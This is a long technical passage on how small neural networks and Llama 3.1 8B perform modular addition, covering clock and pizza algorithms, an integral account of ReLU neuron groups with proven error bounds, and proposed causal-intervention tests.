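The evidence for uniform phases is weaker. At k = 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and a standard deviation of 0.049. For 116 random points on a circle, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean. The phases therefore cover the whole circle without obvious clusters, but they are hardly more evenly spaced than random points would be. Pearce and colleagues' five neurons are much more regular, with nearly equal gaps.

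### From a sum to an integral

Each frequency has over a hundred neurons, too many to follow individually. The poster for *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* prints the input weights and biases of 44 neurons, and the decimals fill a long paragraph. The poster's alternative is to look for a continuous function that describes what a whole group of neurons does. If the phases cover the circle densely enough, we can replace the sum over neurons with an integral over every possible phase φ, as though the layer had infinitely many neurons.

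Take a pair for which cos(w(a−b)/2) is positive. This factor is the same for every neuron in the group, so we can set it aside, along with the constant 2. What remains of a neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2+φ)), and its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc+2φ). The integral over the group is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2+φ)) cos(wc+2φ) dφ

where φ runs over the full circle, from −π to π. Substituting θ = w(a+b)/2 + φ turns the angle in the output weight into 2θ − w(a+b−c). The integrand repeats after a full circle, so the range can stay the same. Expanding the second cosine gives

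cos(w(a+b−c)) ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ + sin(w(a+b−c)) ∫ ReLU(cos θ) sin 2θ dθ

The second integral is zero, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. The first has the value 2/3 found earlier for the clipped wave. So

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2+φ)) cos(wc+2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

The result is the same when cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, because the sign doesn't affect the second harmonic. Putting the common factor back gives logits that are a multiple of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)), as in the pizza algorithm. The integral is π times the coefficient of the second harmonic, so it adds little mathematically to the series for a clipped wave. But it lets us measure how far a finite group of neurons, with its actual phases and weights, differs from the ideal.

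A finite group of neurons approximates the integral by quadrature, a weighted sum of the function's values at finitely many points. We can draw each neuron as a rectangle under the curve. The neuron's input phase sets the rectangle's position, and the integrand's value at that phase sets its height. The rectangle's width is the neuron's weight, meaning the combined size of its input and output waves, scaled so that the widths in a group add up to a full circle. The group's contribution to the logit of c is the total area of the rectangles.

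For a + b = c = 0, the curve is ReLU(cos φ) cos 2φ. It equals 1 at φ = 0, falls to zero at ±45 degrees, dips to −0.27 at about ±66 degrees and returns to zero at ±90 degrees, beyond which ReLU keeps it at zero. The central hump has an area of 0.94 and the two dips have a combined area of −0.28, which add up to the formula's 2/3 after rounding. For a candidate on the opposite side of the circle, the curve is upside down and its area is −2/3.

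A few wide rectangles can approximate the integral closely if they are well placed. The idealised group of five neurons, with phases 72 degrees apart, gave candidate 2 a score of 0.885 for 2 + 0 on the clock face. Multiplying this score by the width of a rectangle, 2π/5, gives 1.11. The exact integral, including its factor of 2cos(w(a−b)/2), is 1.15, so the five rectangles recover 96% of the area.

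The workshop paper claims that this overturns the idea of neurons as mere on-off switches that test for features. The claim is fair for these networks, because a single neuron's activation doesn't indicate whether the sum is 2 o'clock or 8 o'clock, but the group computes a continuous quantity that does. It is a lot to conclude about neurons in general from one family of small networks, and the paper itself calls part of its evidence anecdotal.

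### Measured errors and proven bounds

To test the account, Yip and colleagues compared the rectangles' total area with the exact integral. They tested only |x|/2, the even part of ReLU, because the x/2 part integrates to zero, which leaves the relative error undefined. The errors in the table are fractions of the integral's average size, so predicting zero every time would give an error of 1.

| k | Actual error | Proven bound |
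|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Evaluating the sum for every value of a + b gives the actual errors, which are surprisingly small given how unevenly the phases are spaced. By a rough calculation, 116 equally weighted neurons with random phases would typically miss the integral by about 30% of its average size, while the trained group at k = 12 misses by 5%. The weights must therefore somehow compensate for the uneven gaps. The simplest way would be to give neurons next to a wide gap a larger weight, as a good quadrature rule does. This seems to be the best evidence that the network really approximates an integral, and that the integral is more than a convenient way to describe a large sum.

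The bounds are computed from the weights, without running the network on any pair. For all a, b and c, the slope of the curve that the rectangles approximate never exceeds 2. Within a rectangle, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up the worst case for every rectangle takes one step per neuron and gives a bound that holds for every pair and every candidate. Yip and colleagues then add a second term for neurons whose output phase isn't exactly twice the input phase. At k = 12, this term accounts for about a quarter of the total.

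All four bounds are below 1, so a check that takes little compute can confirm that the integral explains something about the layer. But the bounds are 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors, because the worst case assumes the steepest slope everywhere and errors that all have the same sign. In the real sum, an overestimate on one side of a phase mostly cancels an underestimate on the other. This method would give a bound of about 0.10 even for 116 perfectly spaced neurons, whose true error would be practically zero.

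Uneven spacing between phases makes the problem worse. The rectangles stand side by side, so when their widths don't match the gaps between phases, some end up away from their phases. Centring each rectangle on its own phase would prevent this, but then some rectangles would overlap and others would leave gaps. An overlap and a neighbouring gap partly cancel out, but Yip and colleagues have no computationally efficient way to prove by how much. They conclude that they don't fully understand how the network distributes its rectangles. If the compensation described above is real, it is the part of the mechanism their proof doesn't capture.

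### The other random seeds

The pattern recurs in most of the 151 networks, though each regularity fails in some. Yip and colleagues checked the phases and the errors only in the 100 networks that passed the first test.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Input and output frequencies match in every neuron | 100 of 151 networks |
| Output phase is twice the input phase at every key frequency (R² above 0.9) | 78 of those 100 |
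| Average gap between phases is larger than the standard deviation | 54 of those 100 |
| Actual errors are all below 0.1 | 295 of 358 frequency groups in those 100 |

The first test is strict, and another 27 networks fail it because of fewer than ten of 512 neurons. The 78 networks with phase doubling at every key frequency are about half of those trained.

The third test, for uniform phases, is weak evidence either way. Random phases give a standard deviation about equal to the average gap, so a group with random phases would pass roughly half the time. The last row is more informative. Its errors are on a scale where the integral's average size is 0.85, so the threshold of 0.1 is about 12% of that size. The error is below the threshold in 82% of frequency groups, while a far smaller share of networks have near-uniform phases, so accurate integration evidently doesn't require even spacing.

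For these 295 groups, the median bound on the integral was 0.40, and 99% of the bounds were below 0.85, the value that corresponds to knowing nothing. Yip and colleagues conclude that their method gives a meaningful bound whenever the phenomenon occurs, but they had to run the networks on all inputs to find out where it occurs.

### Why the logits look more like a clock

When Yip and colleagues fitted the clock and pizza formulas to the logits of their main network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%. The pizza formula should have fit better, because the integral predicts pizza logits and the network can only add before its neurons.

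Repeating the fit with only the even part of ReLU, |x|/2, revealed the cause. The pizza formula then explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. So the even part, which does the multiplying, behaves as the integral predicts. The linear part, x/2, only adds, and including it makes the result resemble the clock formula.

Each neuron's input also contains a weaker second wave at twice the main frequency. A neuron with main frequency 12 has a smaller wave at 24, and one with main frequency 22 has a smaller wave at 15, since 44 and 15 are the same frequency when P = 59. The second wave's phase is twice the main wave's phase, plus half a turn. Across the other seeds, around 84% of the neurons have their second-largest wave at twice the main frequency.

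The half turn is a minus sign, so if the second wave has size ε relative to the first, it adds to the pre-activation

−ε[cos(2wa+2φ) + cos(2wb+2φ)] = −2ε cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b)+2φ)

This wave turns with 2φ, exactly like the output weight, so it survives the sum over the group without any clipping. The x/2 part of ReLU passes on half of it. After multiplication by the output weight cos(wc+2φ) and averaging over φ, the contribution per neuron is

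−(ε/2) cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so the contribution to the right answer is positive where the pizza logits are zero. When a = b, the contribution is negative, but the pizza logits are strongest there.

The same contribution can be written as a sum of separate waves, −(ε/4)[cos(w(2a−c)) + cos(w(2b−c))]. These are the waves that cause the false peaks at 2a and 2b, but with the opposite sign. No further multiplication is involved, because each wave depends on only one of the inputs.

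We can estimate how strong the second wave has to be. The main wave contributes about 0.212 |cos(w(a−b)/2)| per neuron, so the two together are proportional to

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| − 2.36ε cos(w(a−b))

With ε = 0.15, this factor stays between 0.35 and 0.71 for all pairs, instead of falling to zero for some. The clock formula would then explain 98% of the variance and the pizza formula 88%, close to the measured 98% and 86%. A wave of this size makes up only 2% of the variance of the pre-activation, which is consistent with the main frequency explaining over 96% in most neurons. Keeping only the main frequency would remove this wave as noise and give the wrong formula for the logits.

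Yip and colleagues reach the same expression by a looser route, treating the second wave as though it passed through a ReLU of its own. Their appendix also gives an integral with both waves and a bias inside one ReLU. They don't evaluate it, but they show that the result is always cos(w(a+b−c)) times a factor that depends only on a − b. The group therefore favours the right answer wherever that factor is positive. (The appendix states that a non-negative activation guarantees this. It doesn't, since a constant activation makes the factor zero.)

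The finding seems to contradict Zhong and colleagues, who reported that the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in a network with constant attention and the same P. But they fitted one circle at a time. If isolating a circle also removed the wave at twice its frequency, that would have removed the correction and left only the pizza pattern.

It may also be relevant to the 2023 network, whose sums were clock-like even at frequencies where attention apparently forms no products. Second waves could explain this, but they would have to be at k = 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9. Nanda and colleagues found only one non-negligible frequency in the embedding besides the five key ones. This counts against the idea, though they might well have treated a wave with 2% of the variance as negligible. Yip and colleagues did not examine that network.

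### What the guarantee leaves out

The proven bounds apply to the even part of ReLU at each neuron's main frequency, which is the part that multiplies. They don't cover the neurons' biases, the contributions that bypass the neurons through the skip connection, or the x/2 part of ReLU, which carries the correction from the second frequency. Yip and colleagues treat the x/2 part as easy to describe because it is linear and its effect on the logits fits in a lookup table with one column for each number. They leave a bound on the complete logits to future work.

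They also haven't yet reached the promised number of steps for the whole layer. Checking the integral takes about one step per neuron plus one per value of a + b, or about 571 in all, but the check starts from a list of phases and widths used in place of the full weight matrices. Their planned future work also includes finding a fast way to check that this list describes the actual matrices well enough.

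A bound below 1 also doesn't guarantee correct answers. It limits how far a group's output can be from the ideal wave, but an error of half the wave's average size could easily move the peak to a neighbouring candidate. Gross and colleagues' proofs for the largest-of-four task guarantee a minimum accuracy. For modular addition, the only evidence that the network answers every pair correctly still comes from running it on every pair.

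The method took a lot of manual work, as Yip and colleagues admit, and it depended on a coincidence of the task. With constant attention, every pre-activation splits into a factor in a − b, shared by the whole group, and a wave in a + b that differs between neurons only by its phase. This split lets them order the neurons by a single variable, φ, and turn the sum over neurons into an integral. *On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that networks with constant and with learned attention implement the same algorithm. But with learned attention, which the 2023 network uses, a neuron's input can already contain products, so it need not split this way.

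## Do other trained networks multiply in the same way?

The dispute over attention is about whether the neurons' pre-activations already contain products. If they do, attention has done part of the multiplication. If a neuron's pre-activation is just one wave in a plus one wave in b, any product in its activation must come from ReLU. Nanda and colleagues fitted only the activations, but later studies also examined the pre-activations, in other small networks and in a language model.

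### Plain sums before the ReLU

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers of neurons. Some of the transformers had constant attention and some had learned attention, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. In all of these networks, the pre-activations of most first-layer neurons closely matched a plain sum:

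cos(wa+φa) + cos(wb+φb)

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), repeats this result and contrasts it with the degree-2 polynomials of the 2023 analysis. But this result describes the neuron before the ReLU, and the 2023 polynomials describe it after. The two can both be true of the same neuron, because the ReLU adds products to a plain sum. For the idealised ReLU neuron without a bias, a plain sum explains 100% of the pre-activation but only 74% of the activation, and products account for another 22%.

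A plain sum fits wide networks better than narrow ones. For P = 59, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 one-layer networks of each kind at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons. In the narrower networks, some pre-activations also contained a weaker second frequency, which became rarer as the width grew. Yip and colleagues found a weaker second frequency like this in networks with 512 neurons, where it made the logits look more like a clock's. If nothing else has the same effect, very wide networks should look more like pizzas.

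McCracken and colleagues also replaced the pre-activations with the fitted sums and checked whether the network still worked. They tested a large grid of learning rates and weight penalties, with ten networks per setting, and counted a setting as a success only if all ten kept 100% accuracy. In MLPs, these sums were enough in every layer for a large part of the grid. In transformers, they were enough only in the first layer, and the sums for neurons in later layers also had to include waves in a + b. This makes sense because the first layer's output already contains such waves.

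This tests multiplication more directly than the 2023 replacement did. Unlike a fitted activation, a fitted plain sum doesn't already contain the product, so in a network with a single layer of neurons, the product has to come from ReLU. But the test measures only accuracy, so it could miss a contribution from attention that improves the network's margin without changing its answers.

### Neurons as detectors

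According to McCracken and colleagues, earlier work had not explained how ReLU neurons produce waves in a + b. They treat a neuron as a detector for groups of numbers. When P = 66 and k = 11, the neuron's wave repeats every 6 numbers, so it responds identically to all numbers in the same coset, meaning those that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. When P = 67, the wave never repeats exactly, but the neuron still responds nearly identically to some groups of numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. The neuron fires most strongly when a is near the peak of its first wave and b is near the peak of its second. Its output weights then favour candidates near the sum of the two peaks.

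This correctly describes when a neuron fires, but a neuron without ReLU would peak at the same inputs. ReLU changes the output only when the pre-activation is negative. On the clock face, 0 + 0 and 6 + 6 have the same answer, but a neuron with phase 0 has pre-activations of 2 and −2 for them. Without ReLU, it would raise the right answer's score for 0 + 0 and lower it by the same amount for 6 + 6. With ReLU, it has no effect for 6 + 6, so its response to the sum no longer averages to zero.

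McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons of this kind fire only on approximate cosets. They acknowledge that the proof is short because their definition covers every wave-shaped response. The proof doesn't give the size of the product.

A second theorem concerns how many randomly chosen frequencies are needed to separate the right answer from the rest. It assumes that each group of neurons already produces cos(w(a+b−c)). By an approximate calculation, ln P frequencies have an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of at least 16% of its own score. For P = 113, ln P is 4.7, and the 2023 network has five key frequencies. In MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of P.

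McCracken and colleagues call the procedure an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that a whole number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders 3 and 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows down the candidates, and the right answer is the one that all frequencies favour. This describes how the network combines its frequencies, but not how it multiplies within each one. McCracken and colleagues say that very different clock and pizza circuits could carry out the same abstract algorithm.

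McCracken and colleagues' results may also explain some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues left unanalysed because their embeddings were not circular. In a network for P = 91, McCracken and colleagues plotted the main directions of the embedding in pairs. Two directions with the same frequency gave a circle, while two with different frequencies gave a more complicated curve. They conclude that all the non-circular embeddings come from pairing directions with different frequencies, although their plots come from a single network. If they are right, those networks also contain circles, and their neurons may multiply in the usual way.

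### Pre-activations with learned attention

*On the geometry and topology of representations* analyzes groups of neurons with the same frequency. If each neuron in a group gives its two waves the same phase, every pre-activation is a weighted sum of the same two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). If the two phases can differ, the pre-activations depend on four quantities, because the waves in a and b can vary independently.

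The study counted these quantities with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. It used two trained transformers published by Zhong and colleagues, a pizza with constant attention and a clock with learned attention. In both, two components explained over 99% of the variance in the group examined, and the points formed the disc expected from adding positions on a circle. In an MLP that concatenates the two embeddings, four components each explained about 25% of the variance.

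So in the clock network, the neurons at k = 21 receive almost exactly what constant attention would give them. This is surprising, because Zhong and colleagues had credited attention with the multiplication. But attention could still supply about a fifth of the wanted wave in a + b through the remaining 1% of the pre-activation's variance. If that 1% were all a wave in a + b, the wave would be about 14% as large as the single waves. The x/2 half of ReLU would pass on half of it, about 0.07, while the neuron itself produces a wave of size 0.27.

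A second wave at twice the main frequency could also matter. With 1% of the variance, it would be a tenth as large as the main wave. By the formula for networks with constant attention, the response for opposite numbers would then be 0.24 instead of zero, compared with 0.76 for equal numbers. The study did find that the logits of these networks form a ring of uneven width, which means the response varies with a − b but doesn't vanish.

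The 2023 network may differ from this one. Attention in its head 2 varies so much that a plain sum would explain only 70% to 80% of the pre-activation of a neuron with input from that head alone. The actual figure is probably higher because heads 1 and 3 add single waves of the same frequency. Even so, attention at k = 52 seems unlikely to contribute as little as it does in this network.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* concludes that the clock does not occur naturally. Zhong and colleagues defined the clock as a network in which attention passes complete waves in a + b to the neurons. The conclusion is plausible for a complete clock, but it doesn't exclude partial products like those in two of the 2023 network's heads. The supporting theorem can't exclude them either, because it assumes that the pre-activations are plain sums.

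The study also surveyed hundreds of one-layer networks for P = 59, recording the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most. If the phases are shared, a should equal b. Most pairs were close to a = b in networks with constant attention and in those with learned attention, and the distributions for these two types were almost identical. In networks with concatenated embeddings, the pairs were spread widely.

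This is good evidence that learned attention rarely gives neurons separate phases, which was one possible explanation of clock logits. It is weaker evidence against attention computing products. A head's products vanish when a = b, so a neuron that receives them can still be most active near a = b.

### Replacing all the weights

In an MLP that receives one-hot vectors directly, each pre-activation is a function of a plus a function of b, so only the nonlinear function can form products. Swaroop tested whether the waves in such a network's weights are enough for modular addition. The network had 256 ReLU neurons and was trained on 30% of the pairs for P = 97. For each neuron, Swaroop extracted the main frequency and the phases of the input and output weights, then replaced all the weights with clean waves.

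The table gives the accuracy on held-out pairs before and after the replacement. The output weights are cosines in both replaced versions.

| Share of wrong training labels | Trained network | Square waves as input weights | Cosines as input weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.91% | 99.79% | 99.88% |
| 10% | 56.63% | 99.54% | 99.57% |
| 20% | 4.36% | 97.78% | 97.66% |
| 30% | 0.23% | 95.48% | 94.05% |

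In the network trained on correct labels, the input weights look like square waves, but replacing them with cosines hardly changes the accuracy. The exact shape of the waves therefore matters little here, as long as the frequencies and phases are right.

Swaroop also tried the replacement at an earlier point in the same network's training, when it had just memorised its training examples and answered fewer than 0.01% of the held-out pairs correctly. Using square waves with the frequencies and phases the network had at that point raised accuracy on those pairs to 81%. Swaroop concludes that the network learns most of the algorithm during memorisation and refines it later.

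However, the individual phases don't need to be precise. Swaroop's constructed networks of the same size use random input phases and set the output phases by the phase-sum rule. They average about 98% accuracy with cosine input weights and 98.5% with square waves. The high accuracies in the table are therefore mainly evidence that most neurons obey this rule, at least roughly. The trained phases do somewhat better than random ones, perhaps because the unwanted waves cancel more completely.

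Swaroop's measurements also allow a rough estimate of the product in each neuron. The input waves of the 212 clearly periodic neurons have a typical height of 0.45, and the effective bias is below 0.05 in all of them. The sum of two such square waves is 0.9, 0 or −0.9, and ReLU clips the negative value to zero. A bias of 0.05 would make the product in the neuron's activation less than 6% smaller than it would be with no bias. These neurons are therefore close to the ideal case, unlike the 79 always-firing neurons of the 2023 network.

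### Addition in a language model

Large language models also place numbers on circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers, instead of adding on a circle of 12 months as they had expected. When they copied the intermediate result from such questions into ordinary addition problems, the model output the corresponding number, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), in over 60% of cases.

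The model computes the sum on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 records a number's last digit. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, describes each circle as a small modular addition. For 6 + 8, the circles with periods 10 and 5 both give 4, and the circle with period 2 gives 0. The model still has to combine a wave in one number with a wave in the other, even though it is not doing addition modulo 12.

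To find where this happens, Feucht and colleagues copied parts of the residual stream from one question to another. For example, copying the part for the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Copying just before the MLP in layer 18 worked 93% of the time for the month and 98% for the number of months to add. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while copying the part for the answer worked 85% of the time.

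Unlike the 2023 analysis, these interventions test what the layer receives and what it produces. They show that for questions about months, this MLP does most of the combining. For ordinary addition, copying one of the two numbers before the MLP worked only 62% to 64% of the time, so earlier layers may already have begun to combine them.

The layer's contribution to addition comes mostly from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer. Setting these to zero reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 follows one of the periods and writes to the circle with the same period. For a given question, the contributions of neurons with the same period add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on that circle, much as a group of neurons does in the small networks.

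But Llama's neurons have multiplication built in. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input, called the gate and the up projection. It applies SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU, to the gate and multiplies the result by the up projection. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use this multiplication in an obvious way, with one sum responding to the starting point and the other to the number added. In one neuron with period 5, the gate responds if the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up projection responds if the number added leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

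It is easy to work out what such a neuron would produce. Like ReLU and GELU, SiLU has an odd part of exactly x/2. If the gate is cos(wa+φa) and the up projection is cos(wb+φb), the odd part gives

½cos(wa+φa)cos(wb+φb) = ¼cos(w(a+b)+φa+φb) + ¼cos(w(a−b)+φa−φb)

This is an exact product. In a ReLU neuron without a gate, the odd part only adds and the even part does all the multiplying, but here the roles are reversed. The wave in a − b is still as large as the wanted wave in a + b, so several neurons must combine to cancel it. In principle, four such neurons could form the four products in the angle-addition identities. The 28 neurons average fewer than five per circle, compared with 44 to 145 per frequency in the 2023 network.

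Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that the split between gate and up projection helps the model combine its two inputs. Their ablations show that the neurons matter but don't test whether the gate forms the product. In the other 11 or so neurons, and in all 28 during ordinary addition, both sums respond to both numbers, so the simple calculation doesn't apply directly.

The other experiments on Llama concern the finished sum. Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers by moving the sum to a different position on the circles, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, so Goodfire describes the evidence as compelling but incomplete. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested the same model on questions about months with sums up to 96. The model correctly answered every question with a sum up to 12, but only 36.3% of all the questions. Further training on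 the task and training that targeted the circles directly each made the circles for the sum in layer 18 more distinct. This strengthens the link between the circles and the task, but it does not show how neurons combine the two inputs.

GPT-J, an older language model, would be a closer comparison with the small networks because its neurons have no gate and apply GELU to a single weighted sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that it also represents numbers on circles, but according to Feucht and colleagues, the 2025 study focused on this representation and didn't demonstrate how the model computes with the numbers.

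## What would a causal test of the multiplication step require?

Feucht and colleagues copied parts of Llama's internal state from one input to another. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on a small modular-addition network, although these networks are much easier to study. One obstacle is that the experiment needs a precise statement of what the network computes, and "the neurons multiply" can mean at least three different things.

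### Copying a variable from one run to another

The method comes from causal abstraction, a framework for checking whether a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. The researcher writes a high-level model, an algorithm with named variables, and then a map that assigns each variable to a part of the network. An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have for a different input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers also call this activation patching or resampling ablation.

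Suppose the high-level model has a variable for the position of a + b on the clock face. We run the network on 10 + 4 and separately on 3 + 5, then copy the activations that should hold the sum from the run on 3 + 5 into the run on 10 + 4. The high-level model predicts that the answer changes from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. If it stays at 2, either the high-level model or its map to the network is wrong.

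Repeating this for many pairs of runs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the share of interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. Ordinary accuracy can't replace this measure. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a network has a particular causal structure when it satisfies a set of statements about what would happen under interventions, and normal inputs leave most of those statements untested.

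A variable can be spread over several parts of the network, for example along a direction in activation space, rather than confined to one neuron. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also covers distributed interchange interventions, which copy such variables. Feucht and colleagues describe distributed alignment search, a method for finding these directions. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a small set of directions until copying along them gives the answers the high-level model predicts.

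### Three models of the same step

For one key frequency w, each of the three models below takes the waves of a and b as input and produces two numbers, x and y. The logit of candidate c is then x cos(wc) + y sin(wc).

| Model | Variables between the input waves and x, y | x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Product model | cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb), cos(wa)sin(wb) | The difference of the first two and the sum of the last two |
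| Sum-wave model | None | cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) |
| Half-angle model | The sum of the two points on the circle, at angle w(a+b)/2 or directly opposite | The same point with its angle doubled |

The product model is the algorithm as Nanda and colleagues wrote it. The sum-wave model describes what the network obtains but not how. The half-angle model follows Yip and colleagues' account of constant-attention networks.

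For 2 + 0 on the clock face, the four products are 0.5, 0, 0.866 and 0, so x = 0.5 and y = 0.866, the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The sum-wave model gives the same point directly. In the half-angle model, the two positions add up to the point (1.5, 0.866), which is 1.73 from the centre at an angle of 30 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 60 degrees again.

The half-angle model's output varies in length with a − b, but for odd P it is never zero and never points in the wrong direction. Adding up several frequencies therefore gives the right answer for every pair (a, b) in all three models, so perfect accuracy is not evidence for one model over another.

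Good fits don't show whether neurons multiply Fourier terms either. The neurons in Yip and colleagues' main network double angles, but the neurons' weaker second wave makes the logits look like clock logits.

The product model implies the sum-wave model, because x and y are the same in both. Evidence for the sum-wave model, such as the 2023 experiments that replaced the activations, is therefore not evidence that the network computes the four products as separate steps.

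### Where are the four products?

An interchange intervention on the product model needs a place in the network that holds cos(wa)cos(wb). No single neuron or weight does. A neuron with a shared phase φ produces, among other terms, a multiple of

cos(wa+φ)cos(wb+φ) = cos²φ cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin²φ sin(wa)sin(wb) − sin φ cos φ [sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)]

Each neuron thus mixes all four products in proportions set by its phase, and many neurons do this at each frequency.

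A weighted sum of the activations can still approximate some of the products. In an idealised large group of ReLU neurons with evenly spread phases, the best such sum explains about 88% of the variance of cos(wa)cos(wb). The output weights use this product only in the difference cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), so the network never needs it by itself. A researcher who trained a decoder for the product could therefore be wrong to conclude that the network computes it.

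The best weighted sum explains only about 41% of sin(wa)cos(wb). Swapping a and b doesn't change any activation in a group with shared phases, so no decoder can separate sin(wa)cos(wb) from cos(wa)sin(wb). A network with shared phases therefore can't contain the product model's four variables, even though it may add correctly. With separate phases, all four products are present in different mixtures, but the output weights still use only x and y.

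Even a successful intervention on one product would be weak evidence that the network multiplies. Suppose we run 10 + 4 and replace cos(wa)cos(wb), which is −0.25, with its value of 1 from 0 + 0. The product model predicts x = 1.75 and y = 0.866, an angle of 26 degrees, which is closest to 1 o'clock. But the logits are weighted sums of the activations, so raising x by 1.25 has this effect in any network with these output weights, however it computed x. The intervention has to come before the ReLU to distinguish the product model from the alternatives.

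Nanda and colleagues also don't state how closely a neuron's product has to match the one predicted from its input weights, so we can't tell what result would count against their claim. The half-angle model has less of this problem because Yip and colleagues measured how far real groups of neurons deviate from their integral.

### Five possible tests

The table gives each model's prediction for one frequency's contribution to the logits, a wave in c with a peak and a height.

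| Test | Product model | Sum-wave model | Half-angle model | Run on small networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the frequency's two read-out sums from another run | Peak moves to the other run's answer | Same | Same | Apparently not |
| Rotate the wave of a | Peak turns by the same angle, height stays constant | Same | Peak turns by the same angle, height changes | Apparently not |
| Double the wave of a | Peak stays, height doubles | No prediction | Peak moves towards 2a | Apparently not |
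| Keep only the even part of ReLU | No prediction | No prediction | Peak stays | Yes |
| Remove neurons with selected phases | No prediction | No prediction | Peak shifts by an amount that follows from the remaining phases | Only in constructed networks |

**Copying the read-out sums** is the easiest interchange intervention but the least informative. Everything after the neurons is linear, so the result follows from sums that Nanda and colleagues had already recorded. Scoring the test by the network's final answer would also be misleading. If the wave for only one of five frequencies peaks at a different number, the other four will often keep the answer the same, whether or not the map is right. The researcher should instead look at that one frequency's wave in the logits.

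Turning the wave of a by the angle for three hours should make that frequency favour a + b + 3. The test has to rotate one frequency alone, because rotating every frequency to match would only replace a with a + 3, an ordinary input. The height of the peak distinguishes the half-angle model from the other two. For 4 + 10, where the numbers are opposite each other on the clock, the half-angle model predicts a height of zero. It predicts that turning the wave of 4 by 60 degrees towards 10 raises the height to half of the maximum, while the other two models predict no change. In networks like Yip and colleagues', the researcher would first have to remove the second wave, because that wave makes the height more even.

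The rotation should take place in the neurons' pre-activations. In a network with learned attention, rotating the embedding would also change the attention weights, which would mix two possible sources of the product. The part of the pre-activations that comes from a is easy to identify when they are close to plain sums, as McCracken and colleagues found in many networks.

Doubling one wave separates the models most clearly. For 2 + 0, doubling the wave of 2 moves the combined point from 30 degrees to 41. The half-angle model doubles this angle to 82 degrees, which is closest to 3 o'clock. Doubling the wave of 0 instead gives a final angle of 38 degrees, which is closest to 1 o'clock. In the product model, the answer remains 2 o'clock in both cases, and the score doubles.

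An idealised group of ReLU neurons with shared phases would follow the half-angle model exactly. A group with evenly spread separate phases would keep the peak at 2 o'clock, but the peak's height would grow by at most 18%, however much larger one wave became, because a ReLU neuron doesn't multiply the waves' sizes properly. Neither kind of group should fully pass the product model's test.

No real input produces a wave of twice the normal size, so doubling a wave isn't strictly an interchange intervention. An unexpected result could mean that the network behaves differently outside its normal range. Copying directions between real inputs has a related risk. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites a warning by Makelov and colleagues that such a change can act through a dormant pathway, which normally has no effect. Changes of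 the same size in random directions would be a useful control.

One test is to keep only the even part of the activation function, which He and colleagues did when they replaced ReLU with |x|. Their network also answered every pair correctly with the exponential function and log(1 + e^(2x)), which have both an even and an odd part, at losses of 0.00065 and 0.0012. Yip and colleagues write that their network would also work with the absolute-value part alone, but they report how well formulas fit the logits and do not report accuracy after such a replacement.

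Neither network has learned attention, but the 2023 network does, and there the same test could help distinguish the products that attention forms from those that the neurons form. A product that attention has already formed passes through ReLU mainly in the odd part, x/2. Dropping x/2 should therefore do more damage at k = 35 and 52, where attention forms products, than at k = 14 and 41. The reverse test, keeping only x/2, would make the neurons a linear layer, so any remaining ability to add would have to come from attention.

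The integral explains a group's result by the spread of its phases, so it predicts which neurons the group can lose. If an idealised ReLU group loses every neuron whose phase lies in one half of the circle, the single waves from x/2 no longer cancel, and the largest leftover is 1.5 times the size of the wanted wave. With |x| in place of ReLU, the same removal does no harm, because two neurons whose phases differ by half a turn have identical activations and output weights.

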